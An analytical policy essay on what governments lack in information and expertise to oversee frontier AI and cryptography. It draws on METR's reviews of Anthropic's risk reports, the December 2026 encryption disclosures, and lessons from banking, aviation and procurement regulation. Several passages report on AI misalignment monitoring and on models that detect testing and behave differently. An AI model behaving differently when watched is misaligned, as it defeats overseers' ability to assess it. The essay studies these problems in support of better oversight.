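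In the United States, a federal task force proposed a National AI Research Resource in January 2023 to give academics computing time, data and software. It recommended $2.6 billion over six years, less than half the estimated hardware cost of Colossus. That averages about $430 million a year, or roughly 0.04% of the annual capital spending on AI that Epoch AI reports. NSF started a pilot in 2024 with help from other agencies and from companies. Nvidia pledged $30 million in computing and software, and Microsoft $20 million in cloud credits. The pilot widened access to compute, but academics still relied on the companies.

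The Energy Department has a more ambitious project, the Genesis Mission. President Trump ordered the department in November 2025 to connect its laboratories' supercomputers, scientific data and AI models in a single research platform. The department is working with Nvidia and Oracle on the Solstice supercomputer. It also has a separate $1 billion partnership with AMD for two machines at Oak Ridge. The companies involved supply equipment and capital, the department hosts the machines, and both sides share the computing time. Such deals let the government obtain advanced chips sooner than it could through its normal budget, but part of the computing capacity goes to its partners.

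Britain plans to expand its public AI research compute twentyfold by 2030. If world compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year for five years, it would increase almost 400-fold, and Britain's public research compute would still fall by about 95% as a share of the total. The European Commission announced a €20 billion fund in 2025 for four or five "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. It expects private investors to contribute, so these would also be joint public-private facilities.

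Public clusters the size of Isambard-AI have a small share of world compute. They can't keep up with the newest frontier models, but they are large enough for many valuable experiments and safety tests. GPT-4 took an estimated 2 × 10²⁵ operations to train. Isambard-AI could perform that many in about three and a half months if it ran at 40% of its theoretical speed and one project had the entire machine. Academics can also download open-weight models and study or modify them with far less compute than it took to train them.

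## What do the companies know that governments do not?

AI companies know which models they run internally, how they trained them, what those models can do, what has gone wrong with them and what the companies plan to build next. Governments learn some of this from publications and legally required reports, but for the most capable unreleased models they depend largely on what companies choose to tell them. The gap is narrower in cryptography and quantum computing, where governments employ specialists who can judge much of what companies report, and intelligence agencies may have secret results.

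*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares four sets of rules as they stood in January 2026: the EU's AI Act with its code of practice, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and a proposed federal law, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It is the main source for the legal duties in the table, which leaves out the federal bill. Some of the EU duties come from the code, which companies sign voluntarily.

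| What the company knows | What it usually publishes | What the law requires | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models exist | Released models and a few unreleased ones | New York: registration of developers. California and New York: confidential quarterly summaries of risks from internal use | The number of internal models and their uses |
| How it trained them | General descriptions | EU: a public summary of training data for models on the market | Most code, data and methods |
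| What they can do | Test scores for released models | California and New York: a report at release. EU: a detailed report for models on the market | Underlying test data and most results for unreleased models |
| What has gone wrong | Selected incidents | Reports of serious incidents, within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California | Near misses and routine operation |
| What it plans | Broad goals | A published safety framework | Timetables and forecasts of future abilities |

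### Models that only the company can use

On 15 July 2026, outsiders could not use Anthropic's most capable model. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls it "Model 2" and also covers Mythos 5, which was slightly less capable overall.

Outsiders sometimes discover how strong an unreleased model is when it solves a famous problem. In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, as The Decoder reported. In November a start-up, Physical Superintelligence, used a non-public Anthropic model to prove the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture about the limits of quantum speed-ups, according to The Quantum Insider. GeekRadar reported in December that an internal OpenAI model had disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, a major open problem in topology. Mathematicians can check such proofs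 without access to the model, but they cannot learn from a proof how often the model failed at similar problems or what else it can do.

Internal models may also work under looser restrictions than the versions on sale. Kwon and Casper note that companies often give their own researchers "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal model may be able to read the company's code, change experimental software and start training runs. Customers, independent researchers and competitors soon report what a model does once it is on sale, but nobody outside the company sees an internal model at work. Regulators in some other industries see products before release. US nuclear inspectors work on site, and drug companies must submit trial protocols and results to the Food and Drug Administration before and during testing.

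Public models alone can give a misleading picture of how fast AI is advancing. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent part of 2026 inside Anthropic studying how much AI speeds up the company's research. It estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's own contribution to research. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone who looked only at public models could reasonably see a single jump, at the Mythos model, and otherwise no change in pace, a reading that is untenable once internal models are included.

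METR's access also affected its view of Anthropic's safety thresholds. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. A regulator with access only to released models would have had little basis for questioning Anthropic about that threshold.

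### Training methods

Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025, according to Stanford HAI. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose about their models, from training data to effects after release. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025.

Changes to the index may explain part of that fall. The 2025 edition added questions about data and monitoring, and it scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. IBM's result shows that a company can disclose far more than most do, although IBM has less to lose from disclosure because it isn't competing to build the most capable models.

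Both figures measure publication, but a company can keep its methods from competitors and still show them to a government in confidence. Confidential access would be enough for most regulatory purposes. For example, an official checking whether a model's test scores are reliable needs to know whether the developer trained it on the test questions, but does not need the developer to publish its training data.

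### Needing information in order to demand it

A regulator normally decides whether an activity falls under its authority, demands information, assesses compliance and then enforces the rules. Kwon and Casper argue that this sequence fails for models used only inside a company. Whether a law covers such a model may depend on its training compute, its abilities or its use. The regulator needs those facts to establish that the law applies, but it cannot demand them until it has done so.

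A federal bill would require developers of advanced AI to give the Energy Department code, training data and model weights on request, but the department would first have to know whom to ask. The bill's main sanction is a ban on deploying a model without complying, and it defines deployment as giving someone access outside the developer's custody. A company could therefore run a powerful model internally for years, in breach of its duty to comply, and the department might never find out unless an employee told it.

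New York's law partly addresses this problem by requiring large developers to register with the state and renew every two years. The register identifies companies but not their internal models. The quarterly summaries required in California and New York give some information about those models, but the companies write them, and neither law gives officials an independent way to check them against the test data. Both laws also require companies to review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither defines the word.

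The EU's position is less certain. Kwon and Casper think the AI Act probably covers most internal use, because a company that connects a model to its own systems arguably puts it into service. No one has yet tested that reading. Even if it is right, the code of practice requires a detailed report on a model only when the company places it on the market. For a purely internal model, the main document officials receive is a general description of the company's safety procedures.

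The argument is weaker for the largest developers, because few companies can afford a frontier training run and officials can easily identify them. American courts have also let agencies demand records to find out whether a law applies. In *Oklahoma Press v. Walling* (1946), the Supreme Court upheld subpoenas for newspaper publishers' records even though the publishers disputed that federal labour law covered them. Congress could give an AI regulator the same kind of power.

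Officials have a harder time finding out which models those companies have. The EU requires developers to notify the Commission when a general-purpose model passes 10²⁵ training operations, but how this rule applies to a model that never reaches the market is open to dispute.

Companies also keep changing their internal models. Kwon and Casper describe a model that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February, with new training and new tools. By March it may be considerably more capable. If the company judges each change to be minor, it need not report any of them to the regulator until the next quarterly summary, which need not include the underlying results.

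### Problems and plans

Incident reporting gives governments some information about failures. California and New York shorten their reporting deadlines to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The reporting rules do not cover the many smaller events that would show whether a company's safeguards usually work.

In October 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models were unlikely to cause catastrophic harm by pursuing aims that their developers did not intend. The three METR researchers worked from the internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version. These examples led them to think that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

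METR's best guess was still that the risk was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause such harm. It gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and training, and called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". More capable models would weaken METR's main reason for thinking the risk was low, so a government that relied on the public report could be right about the risk in July 2026 but poorly prepared to judge the next model.

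Jurkovic and colleagues saw the internal report but not the records behind it, and Anthropic had the right to redact or veto their review. They state that Anthropic made no redactions and that their conclusions did not change during the company's review. Their finding concerns only Anthropic, and it became public because Anthropic let outsiders read a confidential document. Other developers' private evidence could be better or worse.

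Employees are another source of information. Mowshowitz's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* covers the resignation of David Robinson, who led the writing of the safety reports that OpenAI published with its major models. Robinson said that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough and blamed their culture more than any particular rule. A regulator would struggle to find such evidence in a safety report. But officials cannot count on resignations for information, and someone who leaves in protest gives one person's view. California protects certain safety staff who report concerns, while New York's law has no equivalent.

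Governments know least about what companies plan. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has publicly set goals of an automated "AI research intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028. Companies also make more detailed forecasts. Anthropic, for example, showed METR its projections for future models but does not publish them. Officials deciding how many specialists to hire, or when a new rule should take effect, would find such forecasts more useful than a description of last year's model.

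### The cryptography findings of December 2026

In late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic knew about weaknesses in widely used encryption that were unknown to most governments and nearly all users. The episode became confusing because Anthropic had published a different cryptographic result two days before the first official warning.

That earlier result, published on 30 November, concerned lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind two of the new post-quantum standards. Free Press Journal's *AI Fear* reports that an unreleased version of Claude had found a new approach to some of the underlying problems. Anthropic shared the work with the US government and a group of outside cryptographers before publishing it, so specialists could assess it quickly. ITPro's *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* reports that Vadim Lyubashevsky of IBM, a member of the group,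 said even 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations would be far too few for the attack. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) also concluded that the standards were safe from the attack.

On 2 December, the NSA and two other US bodies announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". They saw no immediate and widespread threat. The same day, the NSA urged the operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography. It also told them to find and remove several encryption methods that lack approval for those networks, including some that protect websites and cryptocurrencies. Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the NSA did not say in its guidance that anyone had broken or weakened those methods.

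Britain learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. On 3 December the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that it was new and valid, concerned algorithms now in use and was unrelated to the lattice papers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Whitehouse would not name the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. When asked who had made the discovery, he referred journalists to the NSA. The NCSC kept its existing timetable for changing encryption but stressed that the deadlines were not optional.

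NIST, which sets the civilian standards, posted a short statement late the same day that told organisations to speed up their plans but named no affected algorithm. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) describes how outsiders tried to work out which algorithm it was. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptographic library, inferred from the NSA's guidance that the discovery might be an attack by ordinary computers on 256-bit elliptic curves. The security expert Bruce Schneier said that a reliable source had told him something similar about one such curve, P-256. Neither the companies nor the government has confirmed this.

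On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic said that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. They said they had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They withheld the names of the algorithms, their methods and the exact dates. They also moved the replacement of their own encryption from several years away to the first half of 2027.

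There is a good case for this secrecy, because naming the algorithm would tell attackers where to look, and they might find the flaw before most organisations could replace it. But the companies warn that other laboratories may make similar discoveries, and defenders can make full use of the time secrecy gives them only if they know what to replace first. Soghoian fears a rushed and costly upgrade that could take important systems out of service. The NSA's list of methods to remove partly addresses the problem, since operators can act on it without knowing the reason, but it is mainly for operators of classified and military networks and their contractors.

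The case also shows how much the US government relied on the companies. A mathematical discovery does not clearly count as a "safety incident" under the state laws, and officials would have struggled to ask about a result they did not suspect existed. The companies chose to report it, and US officials then decided which allies to tell.

### A quantum attack that outsiders can partly check

Google had already withheld a method for attacking encryption earlier in 2026, but it let outsiders check part of the claim. Elliptic-curve encryption relies on a calculation that is easy to do and extremely hard to reverse. Shor's algorithm could reverse it on a large enough quantum computer. *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026), by Google researchers and co-authors, estimates that breaking a 256-bit curve would take fewer than 1,200 logical qubits and 90 million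 Toffoli gates, a costly type of quantum operation. On superconducting hardware, it estimates that the attack would need fewer than 500,000 physical qubits and run in minutes.

A year before, Google's Craig Gidney had estimated that a machine with fewer than a million physical qubits could break 2,048-bit RSA in under a week, and had explained his method in full. In 2026 the team published its totals and its assumptions about the hardware but withheld the circuits, the exact sequences of operations. Instead, it released a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic technique that lets readers confirm that Google has a circuit of the stated size without learning how it works.

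The proof covers only part of the estimate. The number of physical qubits also depends on how often the hardware makes errors and how efficiently a machine corrects them, so a reader has to judge those assumptions separately. A zero-knowledge proof works only for claims precise enough for a computer to check, so Anthropic could not use one to show that its monitoring is good.

Other groups are also looking for more efficient quantum attacks, which limits how long secrecy can help. In February 2026 the Sydney start-up Iceberg Quantum introduced a design called Pinnacle, which the R Street Institute describes as part of a wider shift towards more efficient quantum systems.

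### Missing information and the inability to interpret it

One way to tell whether an agency lacks information or expertise is to imagine that a company hands over everything it has. If a competent outsider could then answer the agency's question, the obstacle was secrecy. If the agency still could not answer it, the agency needs expertise, or the science is not good enough yet.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) illustrates the difference with COMPAS, a program that some American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Its developer treats the method as a trade secret, but the program is a fairly simple statistical model that a statistician with access could assess. Frontier models are harder to assess, even with full access to their weights and training records, because some detect when they are being tested and behave differently.

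Rost suggests that disclosure loses its value as AI systems surpass their overseers' abilities. The evidence for a general pattern is thin, because it comes from six ways of governing AI, with Rost as the only rater. Rost also acknowledges that the arrangements for the most capable systems may simply be badly designed. Better institutions might get more out of disclosure than today's voluntary arrangements do.

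METR's work at Anthropic supports a narrower version of the point, because the company also lacks some of the knowledge that a regulator lacks. Researchers from both organisations were very unsure how to fit the internal evidence together, and much of it had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic also redacted much of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Outside readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on a question that people with the full evidence could not settle.

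The volume of material can also overwhelm a small team. In October, Anthropic gave six METR researchers the same access as its employees. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Krell expected the team to spend most of its time keeping up with internal documents, and noted that large banks have teams of resident examiners backed by decades of experience. Others quoted in the article welcomed the arrangement, and six people can still find important faults in the areas they have time to study.

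In the cryptography case, the NCSC had the expertise to assess Anthropic's published lattice research and to state within days that the separate, secret discovery was valid. An agency without cryptographers could have received the same documents and still needed to ask the companies to explain them.

### Where governments know more

Governments hold information about foreign spying, weapons and codebreaking that companies cannot obtain. The NSA, for example, warned in December that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to decrypt later. An AI company can suspect this, but an intelligence agency may know who is collecting the data and what they want.

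Government mathematicians have been ahead of the public before. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, who worked for Britain's signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, devised essentially the encryption system now known as RSA, four years before its American inventors described it. GCHQ did not acknowledge this until 1997. The NSA says it employs more mathematicians than anyone else in the United States, and little about its recent codebreaking is public.

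The NSA may therefore have known about the weaknesses before the AI companies found them. Soghoian stresses that only people with access to classified information can say whether it did. Whitehouse's statement that the discovery was new suggests that Britain had not known, but it does not show whether the Americans had. In 2014 Bloomberg reported that the NSA had exploited Heartbleed, a serious flaw in common encryption software, for at least two years, but the agency denied it.

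The US government uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to reveal a flaw so that companies can fix it or keep it secret so that agencies can use it. Soghoian argues that the process favours secrecy and probably does not apply to weaknesses in the mathematics of encryption. Companies cannot check what an agency has kept secret. Many cryptographers also distrust the NSA because documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that it had inserted weaknesses into security standards. When the NSA tells companies to replace an encryption method without explaining why, they have to decide how far to trust the agency.

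## What happens when a regulator or buyer lacks its own expertise?

A regulator that cannot judge technical evidence may do worse with a safety test than without one, and the companies it oversees tend to take more risk. Buyers without expertise tend to pay more and wait longer. The best evidence for this comes from banking and ordinary government contracts, where researchers can compare thousands of loans or purchases. Frontier AI and quantum computing are too new for such comparisons.

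### How a test can make decisions worse

Suppose a regulator must decide whether a company may release a new AI model that has a 5% chance of a serious defect. Releasing a defective model would cause society a loss of 100 units, and holding back a sound one would lose society 4 units of benefits. Without a test, the expected loss is 5 units from releasing the model (5% of 100) and 3.8 from holding it back (95% of 4), so the regulator should hold it back.

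Now suppose the regulator has a test that catches 90% of defective models and wrongly flags 10% of sound ones. It releases every model that passes and holds back the rest. It releases a defective model in 0.5% of cases and holds back a sound one in 9.5%, so the expected loss falls to 0.88. But if the test catches only 20% of defective models and the regulator trusts it as if it caught 90%, it releases a defective model in 4% of cases. The expected loss rises to 4.38, which is higher than if the regulator had ignored the test.

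| Policy | Loss from releasing defective models | Loss from holding back sound models | Total expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release everything | 5.00 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Hold back everything | 0 | 3.80 | 3.80 |
| Follow a test that catches 90% of defects | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.88 |
| Follow a test that catches 20% of defects | 4.00 | 0.38 | 4.38 |

The regulator could not easily tell from the results which test was better. The good test flags 14% of all models and the poor one 10.5%, so out of 20 models the good test would flag about three and the poor one about two. One solution is to try both tests on models with deliberately planted defects. Of 20 such models, the good test would flag about 18 and the poor one about four. Planting realistic defects takes skill, though, and a test that finds them may still miss kinds of defect that nobody thought to plant. Judging a test therefore requires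 more knowledge than running it and reading the score.

A poor test does harm here because it leads the regulator to abandon a safer policy. If a bad release caused a loss of only 50, the best policy without a test would be to release everything, with an expected loss of 2.5. Using the poor test would then reduce the expected loss slightly, to 2.38. False reassurance is most dangerous when the possible harm is large enough that the regulator would otherwise have been cautious.

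### When supervisors leave

Unlike the company in the example, American savings and loan associations, or thrifts, exploited their regulator's ignorance in the 1980s. Thrifts lent mainly to home buyers, and 12 regional Federal Home Loan Banks supervised them. In September 1983, the regional bank for Arkansas, Texas and three other states moved its head office from Little Rock to Dallas. *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) reports that 37 of the 48 people in its supervision division resigned rather than move. That left only two field supervisors for almost 500 thrifts. Later in the decade, three thrifts per supervisor was considered a normal maximum.

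The resignations created a natural experiment, in which an outside event changes conditions for one group but not for a similar one. The bank's reasons for moving, mainly better transport links, were unrelated to the state of its thrifts. Federally chartered thrifts in the district still had to follow the same rules as those elsewhere. Kandrac and Schlusche could therefore compare how the two groups changed and attribute the difference to supervision.

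By the end of 1985, the risky property investments of thrifts in the district had grown by about 7 percentage points more, as a share of assets, than those of thrifts elsewhere. Thrifts in the district also expanded 15–21% faster. Their reported capital, which absorbs losses, seemed to improve slightly, but much of it consisted of items such as goodwill and deferred losses, which the accounting rules of the time allowed. Without those items, their capital fell by about 1% of assets compared with other thrifts. Even the official measure of capital averaged only about 3.5% of assets.

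An official who only compared the reported figure with the legal minimum would have missed this decline. The system's examiners were in this position, because they checked the books for technical compliance and had no authority to judge what a thrift's loans were worth. Supervisors made those judgements, but most of them had left.

In early 1986, the other regional banks agreed to lend 250 supervisors and examiners for a six-week inspection campaign. The growth in risky lending stopped when they arrived, even though they knew nothing about the local thrifts beforehand. Largely because of what they found, staff sent more than 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department.

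Falling oil prices are unlikely to fully explain the increase in risk-taking. Texas and Louisiana depended on oil, but thrifts in Arkansas also took more risk than those in neighbouring Missouri, and neither Arkansas nor Missouri produced much oil. Similar commercial banks in the district, which had a different supervisor, showed no such increase.

This is strong causal evidence that less supervision led to more risk-taking. The $5.4 billion cost estimate is rougher, because Kandrac and Schlusche get it by multiplying the roughly 24 additional failures they attribute to the gap in supervision by the district's average cost per failure. They also cannot separate the effect of losing expertise from the effect of losing staff, because the district lost both at once. In 1984, the share of trainees among its examiners was about twice the national average.

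Closer supervision does not necessarily reduce useful business. In *The Death of a Regulator*, Granja and Leuz (2017) studied thrifts that came under stricter supervisors when Congress abolished their regulator after the 2008 financial crisis. These thrifts then lent roughly 10% more to small businesses, perhaps because the new supervisors made them manage their lending better.

### When companies supply the measurements

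A regulator can keep its staff and still depend on companies to measure the risks. Basel II, a set of international banking rules that Germany introduced in 2007, let large banks use their own statistical models to estimate how likely each borrower was to default. A lower estimate meant the bank needed less capital for the loan. Supervisors had to approve every model, but many banks had more than 100, with thousands of parameters.

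Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, found that banks' estimates of default risk were much too low under a new system that used those estimates to set capital requirements. Banks moved their loans to the system in stages, so a firm might have loans from two banks, only one of which had already moved that type of loan. Both banks estimated the chance that the firm would default within a year, but only the bank that had moved its loans had a capital requirement that depended on its estimate. For the same firm in the same year, estimates that affected capital requirements were 22–29% lower than those that did not. Had the rules used actual default rates, banks would have needed €34.7 billion more capital for loans under the new system, an increase of 76%.

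The banks seem to have understood the risk, because they charged higher interest on these loans. They also tended to report lower estimates when they had more to gain from them, for example when they were short of capital.

The largest errors were in loans made after the reform. When an existing loan moved to the new system, its estimate did not change significantly, so banks do not appear to have simply rewritten old figures. Behn and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to influence it. To take an invented example, a safety test might catch 90% of defects when researchers first try it, then far fewer once companies must pass it to sell their products.

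The comparison of loans to the same firm is good evidence that linking capital requirements to banks' estimates made those estimates less accurate. Behn and colleagues suggest that the models' complexity made the problem very difficult, if not impossible, to detect. But they did not measure supervisors' expertise, so the comparison doesn't show that better-trained supervisors would have caught it.

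Supervisors could have compared the official default estimates with interest rates, which predicted defaults better. This could have revealed a warning sign without requiring them to understand every model. An AI regulator could look for similar contradictions, such as when a developer tells the regulator a model is safe but sharply restricts its own employees' use of it.

### When the regulator's work passes to company employees

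The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) relies on aircraft manufacturers' employees for part of its certification work. At Boeing, "authorized representatives" act on the agency's behalf to check that designs meet its requirements. This gives the FAA expertise that it would struggle to employ directly, but the representatives still work for the manufacturer.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor repeatedly set off MCAS, new flight-control software that pushed the aircraft's nose down. Congress investigated for 18 months, and the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure published the findings in *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020).

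The committee's staff found that Boeing had known since 2012 that one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond when MCAS activated unexpectedly in a simulator. The pilot called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumes that pilots respond within four seconds. Four authorized representatives knew of the test, but the staff found no evidence that any of them told the FAA. No rule required Boeing to share the result.

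In 2013 Boeing also planned to present the MCAS software as part of an existing system, which made the FAA less likely to ask about it. Boeing feared that describing MCAS as a new function would lead to more certification work and pilot training. An authorized representative agreed to the plan. Three years later, a representative raised concerns inside Boeing about repeated activation and faulty sensor data, both of which contributed to the crashes, but that warning did not reach the FAA either.

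The FAA employed technical experts, but its managers sometimes overruled them and sided with Boeing, in one case over lightning protection on the 787. The offices responsible for approving new systems on the 737 MAX also shared information poorly. In a draft survey of the agency's safety staff, 43% of respondents thought that it delegated too much certification work to industry, and 49% believed that safety concerns would go unaddressed. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the company's representatives who responded reported undue pressure.

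The committee's staff blamed the FAA's weak oversight on regulatory capture, in which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Industry can also gain influence in other ways, such as when staff move between agencies and companies.

The investigation drew on an estimated 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews, but it provides weaker evidence of cause than the banking research. It covers mainly one aircraft, and the committee's Democratic staff wrote the report without Republican co-authors. There is also no way to test whether the crashes would still have happened with a better-informed FAA. The documents do show that people acting for the regulator can know of important evidence that does not reach the officials who decide.

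### What weak buyers pay

Governments often pay very different prices for the same thing depending on who buys it. *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes* (Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues, 2019) describes research on Italy which found that public buyers could have saved 21% of their spending if all of them had paid as little as the tenth who paid least. Inefficiency accounted for 83% of the waste and corruption for the rest.

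Michael Best, Jonas Hjort and David Szakonyi (2023) analysed 16 million purchases by Russian public bodies in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*. They attributed 39% of the variation in prices for closely matched items to the officials and organisations doing the buying. An earlier draft put the share at 60%, so the figure depends heavily on the method. Some officials bought for several organisations, which helped the researchers separate the official's effect on prices from the organisation's. The comparison is evidence that buyers themselves cause much of the difference in price, but it does not identify the skill that makes a good buyer.

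The Russian data also suggest that the best purchasing rules depend on who applies them. A policy that favoured domestic suppliers improved results when less effective officials ran the purchase, but not when more effective ones did. A government that copies another country's purchasing rules may therefore get different results if its officials are more or less effective than that country's.

Price matters less in complex projects, where much of the cost comes from delays and changes after the buyer signs the contract. Decarolis and colleagues examined 122,533 US federal contracts for services and construction between 2010 and 2015. They measured the competence of 96 government bureaus using an annual survey in which employees rated the quality of their own unit's work.

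Comparing these ratings directly with results would be misleading, because highly rated bureaus often have the most difficult contracts. NASA and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had the highest ratings, but their contracts ran over time and budget more than those of the Departments of Justice and Veterans Affairs, which had the lowest. The researchers therefore used the deaths of relatively young, well-paid managers and office staff. A sudden death can disrupt a bureau but has no obvious connection with the difficulty of its contracts.

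Researchers estimated that raising a bureau's competence by one standard deviation, a measure of the typical spread between bureaus, would reduce delays by 23%, cost overruns by 29% and the number of renegotiations by about half. If every bureau had matched the competence of one of NASA's research centres, which ranked near the top 10%, overruns would have fallen by $14.7 billion, about a third of the total in the sample.

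The estimates are causal only if the deaths affected contracts solely through the bureau's competence, which is hard to prove. They are also about ten times as large as those from a direct comparison. This could be because the best bureaus handle harder contracts, or because the method is flawed. Even if the estimates are right, "competence" here covers everything from technical skill to good management, and cooperation between colleagues seemed to matter most, so hiring a few specialists might achieve much less.

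In *Procurement and Infrastructure Costs* (2023), Zachary Liscow, Will Nober and Cailin Slattery surveyed officials and contractors about how American states buy road works and compared the answers with what the states paid. A one-standard-deviation increase in the reported use of consultants was associated with costs almost 20% higher per mile. States with more transport staff per resident tended to pay less. These are correlations, and a state may hire consultants because its projects are difficult. Still, they give little support to the idea that a buyer can cheaply replace its own staff with advisers.

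### Why using research requires doing research

A company or agency cannot always catch up on a subject by reading about it when the need arises. In the best-known explanation, *Absorptive Capacity* (1990), Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued that research produces new knowledge and also builds absorptive capacity, the ability to understand and use what others discover. They reasoned that people learn new things most easily when they can connect them with what they already know.

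An organisation that does no work in a fast-moving field may not see why a new result matters, so it has no reason to start investing and falls further behind. Cohen and Levinthal thought some firms would never catch up.

They also argued that an organisation's capacity depends on how well its members share what they know. One expert can bring in outside findings, but colleagues need enough background to act on them. The FAA had capable engineers but still failed to share knowledge well. The importance of cooperation in American purchasing offices also fits the theory.

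Cohen and Levinthal tested their argument with data on 1,719 business units in 318 American companies. If firms did research only to make discoveries, easy access to other people's discoveries would encourage them to do less. Firms tended to spend more on research when the outside knowledge they needed was harder to learn, which suggests that they also do research to help them learn from others. This supports the theory but does not prove it, because the data show only a correlation and the study did not directly measure firms' ability to learn. The theory also concerns companies, which profit from learning in a way that a government agency does not.

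A regulator or buyer without its own expertise may not know what to ask about a company's results. Suppose a developer reports that its model failed to complete a cyberattack. Someone who has run such tests would ask whether the model had the right software tools and could process enough text, because lacking either can cause a failure. A reader without that experience would see only that the model failed. Similarly, a physicist who has operated a quantum processor would ask whether a company discarded failed runs before calculating its error rate.

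Cohen and Levinthal's argument implies that government researchers need to work on problems close enough to the leading companies' products to understand them, but the government does not need to build competing products. The theory does not specify how close the problems must be.

### Arguments against relying on expert agencies

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that regulators cannot gather the detailed, constantly changing information that good AI rules would require. On this view, early rules fix answers to questions that are still changing, and large technology companies shape the rules to their own advantage. Dickinson would rely mainly on general law, such as liability for harm and the prohibition of fraud, which courts can apply to new technology case by case.

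The German banking reform gives this argument some support. The new system was complicated and meant to make banks safer, but complying with it was so expensive that only the largest banks adopted it. The reform helped these banks expand, and their lending grew by about 9% relative to that of other banks.

Dickinson argues more convincingly against detailed rules than against public expertise. A court hearing a claim about a harmful model also needs an expert to explain whether the developer was careless. General law mostly applies after the harm has occurred, which is a serious drawback if the harm could be very large. It also does little to help a government decide whether a product is worth buying.

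Expertise also has a political drawback. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) points out that the knowledge that makes an agency capable also makes its decisions harder for courts, legislators and the public to follow. The US Supreme Court has taken power away from expert agencies. In 2024 it ended judges' deference to these agencies' interpretations of law, and in June 2026 it ended Congress's ability to protect their heads from dismissal by the president. The federal government is also cutting its expert workforce, even as it reports more than 3,600 uses of AI.

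Caputo thinks AI could ease the conflict by translating technical records into plain terms and helping outsiders check an agency's reasoning. This might let a small staff oversee more material. But the agency would still have to judge the AI's work. If it trusted a weak AI reviewer, it would make the same mistake as the regulator in the invented example.

### How far the evidence carries over to AI and quantum

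The general pattern in the banking research probably applies to AI. Companies have incentives to take risks when nobody competent is watching, and to produce favourable measurements when the results determine what they are allowed to do. AI companies' safety frameworks create the second incentive whenever a company's own test determines whether it must add costly safeguards. The percentages are specific to banks and government contracts, so they are not a basis for predicting the effect of hiring more AI specialists.

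Gaps in expertise could matter more in AI than in thrift supervision, partly because AI changes so quickly. Thrift supervision stayed weak for about two years after the move to Dallas. At the pace UK AISI estimated in February 2026, the length of cyber task a model can complete would grow about 34-fold in that time, so an agency that lost its testers for two years would have to relearn much of the subject. It would also struggle to borrow replacements because few government bodies test frontier models, whereas the Dallas office in 1986 could call on 11 other regional banks whose staff did the same job.

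AI regulators also have less experience to learn from than bank regulators. Many firms borrow and some default every year, so researchers could show that German banks' estimates were too low. There are far fewer frontier AI models than borrowers, and the most serious harms are rare or have not happened. A developer could understate a small chance of disaster for years before there was evidence that its estimate was wrong.

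AI standards are also less settled. Specialists still disagree about how to measure many dangerous abilities in AI models, whereas banks and supervisors agree on what a default is, and a cost overrun is the difference between two sums of money. This disagreement gives developers more freedom to choose a favourable test. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) adds that a regulator can require transparency and still be unable to judge whether a system is transparent. Buyers face a similar difficulty, which gets worse when a supplier updates an AI model after the sale.

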